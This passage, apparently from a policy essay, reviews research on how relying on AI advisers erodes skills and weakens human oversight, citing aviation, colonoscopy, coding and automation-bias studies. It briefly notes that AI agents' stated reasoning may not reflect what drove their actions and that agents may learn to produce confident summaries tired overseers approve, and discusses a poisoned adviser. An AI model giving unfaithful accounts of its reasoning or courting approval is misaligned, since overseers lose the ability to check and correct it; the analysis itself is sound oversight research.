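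Pilots who watch a computer navigate for hundreds of hours a year may forget how to navigate partly because they aren't really watching. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. It was something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% of the time with it off. The pilots whose minds wandered most made the most navigation errors and took longest to sort out the false airspeeds. This is a correlation among 16 people, and general carelessness could explain both the wandering and the poor performance. A stated purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to follow the flight, but these pilots spent some of that time thinking about other things.

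Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once, so they can show that experienced pilots are bad at some unpractised tasks, but not that the same pilots used to be better. All 16 reported thorough early training with beacons, which makes forgetting the likelier explanation. A 1971 experiment they build on does have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had got significantly worse. Those pilots had not flown at all in the meantime, though, whereas airline pilots fly constantly and watch a machine do most of the flying.

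Manual skills also decline, though it takes a sensitive test to detect this. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or time since flight school.

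*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged 15,000 flight hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month, while the first officers averaged 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven captains strayed outside the limits that a licence test allows, compared with two first officers. The captains were also twenty years older and flew a far heavier aircraft, so practice was not the only difference between the groups. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also found that 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots in Gillen's research rated their own skill higher than their flying justified.

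These results are more consistent than they seem. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and their pilots were volunteers, who may be better than average. The Haslbeck studies measured small deviations in pilots chosen at random. Pilots who rarely practise seem to fly less smoothly but adequately, as Bainbridge predicted for a skill that loses its timing. They lose more of their ability to keep track of where they are, what comes next and whether the instruments make sense, which is the part of flying most like desk work.

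### Doctors who use an AI adviser

An AI adviser is more like the software doctors use in colonoscopy than like an autopilot. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for evidence that AI erodes doctors' clinical skills and found only one study that measured this directly.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four endoscopy centres in Poland to compare colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

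Other explanations are plausible. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that nobody assigned patients or periods at random, and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find less with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had only changed their habits. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard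 to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, accepted the fall but objected to the alarm about it. They call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, which does harm only if the institution fails to keep the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

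*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial that found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. The share fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

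Two features of the Norwegian trial make it a weaker rebuttal than it looks. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but fade once the AI is gone. If so, it was probably a habit of waiting for the AI's mark. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but doctors can presumably recover from a habit faster than from a lost skill.

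### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments, which recruited 1,222 Americans and analysed 1,058 of them. Some participants had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that was preloaded with the answer to each problem. Typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After 5 to 12 problems the chatbot was removed without warning, and everybody was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

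| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants who had the chatbot could pass that filter by copying. In the next experiment they screened people with a test before anyone had the chatbot, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in giving up was not significant, though it reappeared in the reading experiment.

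In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. People chose how to use it, so some of this gap may come from differences between the groups, although they had scored about the same on the test beforehand.

People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but those without a chatbot had just warmed up by doing a dozen problems themselves, while many of the others had been copying. Liu and colleagues suspect that expectations changed too, because working something out feels slow after getting answers in seconds. They tested people immediately, so they cannot say whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months. The volunteers also got the same pay however they did, whereas an official drafting for a minister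 has better reasons to persist. The experiment is a fair model of what happens when the office AI goes offline for an afternoon, but it is a poor guide to the effects of using AI for ten years.

### Beginners who learn with the machine

The most direct test of never-skilling at work involved programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to write two features with a code library they had never used. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other worked by hand. Both groups then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to the account published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study. The group with AI also finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding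 tools, so the result ran against its commercial interest.

The groups differed most on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers who worked by hand ran into more errors, and Anthropic's explanation is that they learned debugging by fixing them. This closely matches Bainbridge's condition, use with feedback. The programmers who used AI met fewer errors and so missed most of that practice. An official who checks a machine's draft needs the same kind of skill, because they have to notice that something is wrong and work out why.

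Some programmers who had AI scored nearly as well on a quiz as those who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped people by how they had used the AI. Four who handed over the whole task were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the group without AI. Four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the AI. Everyone took the quiz right after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last.

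Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a weaker version of the same pattern with logic puzzles. They analysed 124 graduates who used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request revealed the place of one object and cost a little of the participant's bonus. People without AI improved most, by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one between no AI and cheap AI would still arise by chance almost one time in ten, even on a lenient test. All three groups ended up equally accurate, but those who had cheap AI were slower. After adjusting for ability and effort, the number of requests predicted little about how much people improved. People who spent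 longer on a puzzle before asking learned more.

Other studies did not find a loss of skill. The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI, up from 31.9%, and were no worse than before when they stopped using it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem solving. They consider it an open question whether generative AI will have the same effect. They think it might not, because a language model can also compose the thought, which a calculator leaves to the person.

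The division of labour may explain much of the disagreement. The Norwegian trainees still did the whole examination, with marks on the screen. The puzzle solvers got one object at a time and had to work out the rest. Some of the programmers handed over everything and learned little. The tasks and measures differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the losses seem to grow as the machine does a larger share of the thinking.

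### Riding on old skills

Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The former manual operators had learned by running plants themselves. The automated plants depended on that knowledge whenever something went wrong but did nothing to replace it. The same concern applies to any workplace in its first years with AI.

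An organisation whose staff used to do the work themselves gets good results from automation and has no apparent reason to worry. The staff's experience lets them catch the machine's mistakes, and managers credit the system with safety that comes partly from that experience. The shortage of skill appears when those people retire, by which time the organisation may have nobody left who can teach the job. Casner and colleagues give a similar warning about their encouraging findings on hand flying. They write that the findings hold for pilots who mastered the skill to begin with, and that a cut in early training could invalidate them.

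Almost all the strategic staff who use AI in 2026 are former manual operators in Bainbridge's sense, since they learned to read, draft and argue before AI could do it for them. If officials find that AI drafts are safe when an experienced officer checks them, that result depends on the officer's skill as well as on the AI. Many of the officers who will manage the CIA's planned teams of AI agents are only joining now, and may not gain the same experience.

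### What routine staff work teaches

Direct evidence about these officials is missing. Margondai and colleagues count the field evidence for AI deskilling in any profession as one contested medical study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) report in *Brainrot* that they searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025, about 18,000 of them in 2025 alone, and found none on deskilling. The nearest thing to a measurement of office work is a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), which Margondai and colleagues describe. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey recorded self-reported effort on one occasion, so it doesn't show what those workers could do a year later without the AI.

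Nobody has measured which staff tasks teach what, either. Bainbridge's two conditions, frequent use and feedback, at least allow a guess.

Handing summarising to an AI may harm analysts' skills more than handing over most other tasks, though it looks like the safest task to delegate. A junior analyst who condenses forty reports into one page has to read all forty, and in doing so learns how each source usually sounds and what an ordinary week looks like. Without that knowledge, the analyst cannot recognise anything unusual. Bainbridge noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at for their own task, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing it in other variables. Similarly, an analyst who reads only the AI's summary no longer sees most of the detail in the reports, and may miss odd behaviour there.

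Writers often discover a gap in their argument while writing a first draft. Drafting also brings junior officials their most regular feedback, which is a senior colleague's corrections. If a model writes the draft, the senior colleague is correcting the model's reasoning, and the junior official passes the corrections on. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which 54 people wrote essays, some with a language model. In the first session, 83% of those who used the model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Other researchers have published criticism of the experiment's methods, and Margondai and colleagues treat it as suggestive at most. But the result is consistent with Canter's worry about Pentagon staff who cannot explain how they reached a conclusion.

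Writing regular country updates is dull, but much of its value may lie in the repetition. An analyst who writes one every week remembers names, dates and precedents. A database holds them too, but the analyst has to think to look them up. The work also maintains the analyst's situational picture, the running understanding of current affairs that comes from working on them. This picture is separate from skill and goes out of date much faster.

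Coordination teaches officers what other departments want and which objections are serious. Letting AI agents collect the updates, as Canter suggests, would save a lot of time, but it would also remove many of the conversations in which a new officer learns that an office is unhappy with something it has formally agreed to.

Plenty of routine work teaches very little, such as routing a task to the right office, formatting slides and chasing a late reply. The argument for reallocating skill is a good one for these chores, because automating only them would give an agency's analysts more time for analysis and barely reduce what they learn. But the analysts may not use the time that way. Some of the attention that automation freed for the pilots in the simulator went to nothing in particular, and strategic staff are more likely to spend the extra time on more papers.

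Mid-career desk officers probably have more skill to lose to AI than senior officials, and would lose it sooner, because they still read the traffic and write the papers every day. Many senior officials stopped drafting long before AI, and they resemble the long-haul captains, who have a great deal of experience but few recent landings. Desk officers would still write fluently for years, but if the pattern from the cockpit holds, they would first lose the habit of noticing that a report doesn't fit, and a colleague reading their papers would not see the difference.

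Junior analysts face the larger risk because they have no earlier skill to rely on. Agencies give them summaries, updates and first drafts because those tasks are simple and necessary, and AI does them well largely because they are simple. So the apprenticeship can disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Junior analysts could still learn a great deal by using AI as the better programmers did, asking it to explain or to argue back while doing the thinking themselves. In that small sample, this took only two and a half minutes longer than handing the task over. But people with a deadline tend to hand the task over, and their supervisors see a good paper either way.

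Those supervisors would also find it hard to notice the problem. Wu and colleagues used people's performance during the phase with AI to predict how they would do alone afterwards. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A head of analysis who has seen only a recruit's AI-assisted papers has the same kind of evidence, and would probably overrate the recruit too.

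## Checking an adviser that is usually right

An official who leaves analysis or drafting to an AI adviser still has to decide whether to pass the result on. Official rules, such as those of Britain's Ministry of Defence, depend heavily on that decision. Bainbridge gave two reasons why people monitor machines badly, even though monitoring looks like the easy part of an automated job. They cannot stay alert for faults that rarely happen, and they may be unable to tell when a machine that outperforms them has made a mistake.

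### Watching for rare faults

The first reason comes from vigilance studies, which test how long people can keep watching for something that seldom happens. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little changes. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring and that an automatic alarm has to do it for them. But somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log was a classic way to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

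The half-hour limit may not apply to strategic staff, who read a new paper each time instead of staring at a dial. The bigger problem is that faults are rare. Suppose that an AI adviser makes one serious mistake in every hundred papers and that a proper check takes twenty minutes. Officials would spend about 33 hours checking for every mistake they found, even if their checks caught every one. After a month without finding anything, most people would start to skim. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers are therefore more likely to miss a mistake by a better adviser, even though it makes fewer of them.

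Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Language models do badly by this standard, since their false statements usually read as well as their true ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An official who is reassured by the number of footnotes without checking them is like an operator who fills in the log without reading the numbers.

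Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers alert by planting known errors in the output and seeing whether anyone catches them. Bainbridge had objected to a cruder version, making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted would avoid most of that problem, but an invented claim about a rival's forces could mislead strategists if no one kept track of it.

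### When the monitor is the weaker judge

Bainbridge thought the second problem, checking a machine that does the job better than the operator, was more serious. If the decisions follow fully specified rules, the computer applies them faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, so nobody can check as it runs that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if managers brought in the computer to make up for inadequate human judgment, the operator has no good reason to prefer their own answer when the two differ.

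Strategic staff are only partly in this position. There are no set rules for working out what a foreign government intends, so staff cannot check whether the machine followed them. Agencies also seem to have adopted AI mainly to save time, not because they thought their analysts had poor judgment. An official who could have written the same paper with two more days can judge it by what they would have written, at least until the skill fades. Checking becomes impossible when the adviser finds something the official would have missed even with those two days.

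A system that assesses a rival's intentions might do that. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have tested machine learning to predict adversaries' attacks. Suppose a rival is massing ships near a disputed island. An AI adviser estimates a 20% chance that the rival will seize the island within six months, and its assessment is that the ships are there mainly to gain leverage in trade talks. An official has a day to review the assessment.

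The official can check that each report the paper cites exists and supports the claim, and that five reports don't all repeat a single source. This is dull work, but any careful person with access to the reports can do it. The official can also check the arithmetic. If the paper gives a 50% chance that the rival will finish its preparations and a 60% chance that it will then attack, the chance that it does both should be 30%.

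Omissions are harder to find. A checklist will show whether the paper covers the weather, the rival's exercise calendar and its domestic politics, but it only catches gaps that somebody anticipated. The official needs a picture of the situation to notice that a normally talkative ministry has gone quiet, and someone who has read only the AI's summaries doesn't have much of one.

The official cannot check the adviser's weighing of the evidence in the same way. Judging whether the ships are there for leverage or invasion requires deciding which of two contradictory intercepts to believe, and how much the rival's leader minds looking weak. An official who thinks 40% is more reasonable may be right, but has little basis for this beyond an impression, and the adviser has read far more. Only an analyst who is better than the adviser at such assessments could reliably correct it, and an agency with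 such an analyst available would not need the adviser's opinion.

Events won't settle the matter either. If the rival leaves the island alone, both 20% and 40% look like sensible estimates. It would take about thirty comparable forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence whether events the adviser rates at 20% happen 20% or 40% of the time, and no ministry has had that many comparable island crises.

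Bainbridge suggested that the computer should make its decisions by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An operator who disagreed could then trace the decision back to the step where the disagreement began. An AI adviser could similarly set out its argument in steps for an official to contest one by one, as a good human analyst does. But those steps may not be how it reached its conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning AI agents give does not always reflect what drove their actions. An article in War on the Rocks about strategically creative AI systems, which it calls "alien oracles", adds that the more creative an AI is, the harder it is to understand. If so, staff will have the most trouble checking the advice they could least have produced themselves.

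### How far soldiers defer to AI

Experiments in security settings give less support than one might expect to the idea that people will approve whatever a machine recommends without checking it. Many writers on military AI assume that they will.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

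Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and trust it without knowing its limits. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on AI, not how often that was a mistake. Some of that reliance made sense, because people who couldn't tell the aircraft apart had good reason to take advice. Those who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

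In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

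Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, while the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would give. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets are "probably not representative of the average military right now".

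In the cadet experiment, both groups "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The paper reports 516 trials, close to the roughly 520 expected if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who chose correctly, heard the AI confirm the choice and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

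An Israeli study gives better evidence of distrust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to rely on a machine. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that it compared two sources of advice,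 and people can defer less to a machine than to an officer but still miss the same bad recommendation from both.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied officers much closer to strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the US military trains many of its future generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) puts the sample at nearly 100. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. The prospect of heavy civilian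 casualties reduced trust most.

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic-level decisions, but the officers read about the US Army using a new technology in a large war, and *Trust but verify* describes the same results as being about the battlefield. The officers also never received a recommendation to accept or reject, so the survey shows what senior officers want from AI but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Lushenko then surveyed almost 500 cadets in university officer training, who trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were even more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This fits poorly with the caution of the West Point cadets, though Lushenko measured stated trust and the West Point study measured behaviour.

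The aircraft experiments tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they fail to act because the machine omitted an issue. An official who relies on an AI's summaries risks making the second error every day.

### People who supervise AI agents

Studies of people supervising AI agents are closer to desk work, because the supervisor checks a long piece of work instead of a single label. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault with no visible symptom. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

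This is probably the most likely way for a conscientious official to get the island assessment wrong. After confirming that the sources exist and the numbers add up, the official would feel that they had checked the paper and would be more confident in the 20%, even though those checks didn't test the judgment behind that figure.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a second problem, "approval fatigue". Agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving, and the agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the job wears down the attention and skill it requires. They also suggest that developers who treat users' approval as a sign of success may end up training agents to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Their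 position paper draws on other people's research and on developers' accounts of their own boredom. The CIA's planned teams of agents would give intelligence officers the same job of supervising them.

It is uncertain how well this research carries over to government offices. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most studies of oversight either give people artificial checking tasks or offer frameworks and theory, and researchers are only beginning to look at how people oversee AI in their actual work.

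### A human in the loop

Governments usually respond to these risks by promising to keep a human in the loop, so that a person takes part in the machine's work or approves its results. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this creates a false sense of security, because adding a person does not in itself make a machine safer. It can also make accidents more likely by giving a decision-maker who is already under stress more to think about. Kahn thinks the main danger lies in how people and machines work together, especially in automation bias, more than in the machine's autonomy.

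Sometimes a person should let an automated system work without intervening. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The US Navy's flight manual instructs the pilot, who is still responsible for the aircraft, to "attempt to remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

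The Navy can give that order because it has good evidence that the computer does better. Launches are frequent and similar, and everyone sees at once whether the aircraft flew. A foreign ministry has no comparable record of how well an AI adviser judges a rival's intentions. The example shows that human control is not always safer, but not that officials should stay out of strategic assessments.

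A human may also be in the loop for reasons other than catching errors. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. An official who signs an assessment takes responsibility for it, which has some value even if the official could not have improved the assessment. But a government that keeps a person in the loop for this reason should not count the signature as a check on accuracy.

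Military personnel have wrongly overruled machines and wrongly trusted them. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In 2003 failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A rule of distrusting the machine might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but the *Vincennes* crew would have spared the airliner if they had trusted theirs.

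A more recent case is still in dispute. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. If old intelligence was the main cause, someone could have caught the problem by checking dates, whereas over-reliance would mean that people could have objected but did not. The strike was a targeting decision, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat advice on whether to fight.

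### When overruling makes the advice worse

If an adviser is better than the person checking it, overruling it will usually make the result worse. Most discussion of monitoring assumes that a person who overrules the machine improves the result.

Suppose an AI adviser is right on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, an official working alone is right on 65, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 41 questions, with the adviser right on 28 of those and the official on 13. If the official always insists on their own answer, the score falls from 80 to 65. If they overrule the adviser in a random half of the disagreements, it falls to about 72. But if 5 of the adviser's 20 mistakes come from misquoted sources and the official corrects only those, the score rises to 85, which is better than either could do alone.

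In practice, people often misjudge when to disagree with an adviser. Lushenko cites research by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Bainbridge reported a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

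The errors a person can usefully catch depend on where that person is stronger than the machine. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a scientist who worked with a team of AI agents and caught 12% of the specialised agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third. Catching these errors often required scientific judgment or checking whether the results made physical sense, while the agents often found problems in code and logs. Although the scientist caught only a small share of the errors, they helped with judgment, which is where the official with the island assessment was weakest. The scientist could compare the output with known physics. An official who has spent ten years on one country may sometimes have a similar advantage, but has no equally firm standard to check against.

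Two advisers with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps the second system's errors were easier to identify.

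Officials will keep some advantages over even a very good adviser. They may know something that nobody gave the adviser, such as what the rival's ambassador said at dinner. They can also separate the estimate from the decision. An official alarmed by the island assessment can recommend preparing for an invasion because a 20% chance is too high to ignore, without claiming that the chance is 40%.

All of this is easier if the official knows whether the adviser's judgment is better than their own, but there may be no track record that shows this for questions about a rival's intentions. The West Point cadets sensibly gave more weight to an adviser when they heard that it was well tested, but that information is useful only if the tests were good. If the adviser does have a good record on similar questions, the official should correct the double-counted source, add what the ambassador said and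 have the adviser estimate the chance again. If the answer is still 20%, the official should probably accept it, even if it feels too low.

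## Taking over the hardest cases

Sometimes the adviser gives no answer, or nobody can trust its answer any longer, and the official has to do the work alone. Bainbridge thought this takes an up-to-date picture of the situation as well as skill.

### Why operators came in early

Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over. Bainbridge explained that they wanted to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator's "working storage" held the predictions and decisions the operator had already made from the readings and would need again. For example, an operator might have worked out that a tank would be full in an hour and that the valve could stay as it was until then. An operator who has to take over suddenly has none of this, and decides on minimum information until there is time to check and think.

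Suppose two officials cover a border dispute between two foreign states. One has written the weekly update for a year, while the other has read an AI summary every morning but never worked on the file. One evening, soldiers on the border open fire, the AI is unavailable, and the minister wants a page of advice by seven the next morning.

Both officials know the names, the treaty and roughly how many troops are there. But the official who wrote the updates predicted on Monday that both armies would pull back. The shooting means that something behind that prediction was wrong, and this official has some idea what it might be. The official who read summaries has no prediction to revise and, even if the better analyst of the two, would spend the night finding out what the other already knows.

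Governments have always coped with some of this, since diplomats change posts every few years and take over files they have never worked on, usually with a handover note. A new desk officer can also telephone the old one, but if an AI has kept the file, there may be no colleague to ask. While the AI is working, it is probably a better source than most predecessors, because it has read everything and can answer questions at any hour, so the official is in trouble only when it is unavailable or wrong.

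Officials also tend to have more time than pilots. Bainbridge sorted failures by how long the process can be left alone. If it can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it can't wait more than a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and failure would do too much harm, nobody should build the plant. In between, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they need no thought. Diplomats have similar responses, such as a holding statement or a request for clarification. These might gain a day if the other state is willing to wait, but getting a feel for a country probably takes weeks.

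### Five events that return the work to people

Five kinds of event could force strategic staff to take over from an AI tool: an unprecedented situation, a compromised or deceived system, a classified network without the tool, the loss of a supplier, and a disagreement between rival systems. The public record for 2025 and 2026 covers some of these much better than others.

#### An unprecedented situation

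On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine Wired asked four AI services about the capture that morning, using free versions of the general chatbots. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation.

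*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, attributes the models' errors about the raid to a failure to search the web, which is a better explanation than that their training data ended before it. When the magazine's researchers put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it answered correctly because this time it had searched the web. An automatic step decides whether each question needs a search, and users aren't told when it decides wrongly. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. This is worrying because real surprises often look like fraud at first.

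These were consumer products, and an AI adviser with a constant feed of government reporting should do better. But anyone could check the news within a minute to see whether a president had been captured, while a ministry that receives the first odd report of a secret mobilisation can't check it that way.

#### A compromised or deceived system

There seems to be no public case from these two years of a hostile state corrupting an AI adviser that officials relied on. Secrecy may explain this, and a successful deception would stay hidden. The discussion so far relies on hypothetical cases. Erskine and Miller describe one from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, the "Poisoned System", in which a state's autonomous system starts a war by mistake.

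Deception would probably cause the worst kind of takeover. If an official learns that someone has been feeding the adviser false reports, its summaries from the past six months are suspect too. The official then loses both the adviser and the material needed to work out what is happening without it, much as the crew of Air France 447 lost the autopilot and reliable speed readings together when the plane's probes iced over.

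#### A classified network without the tool

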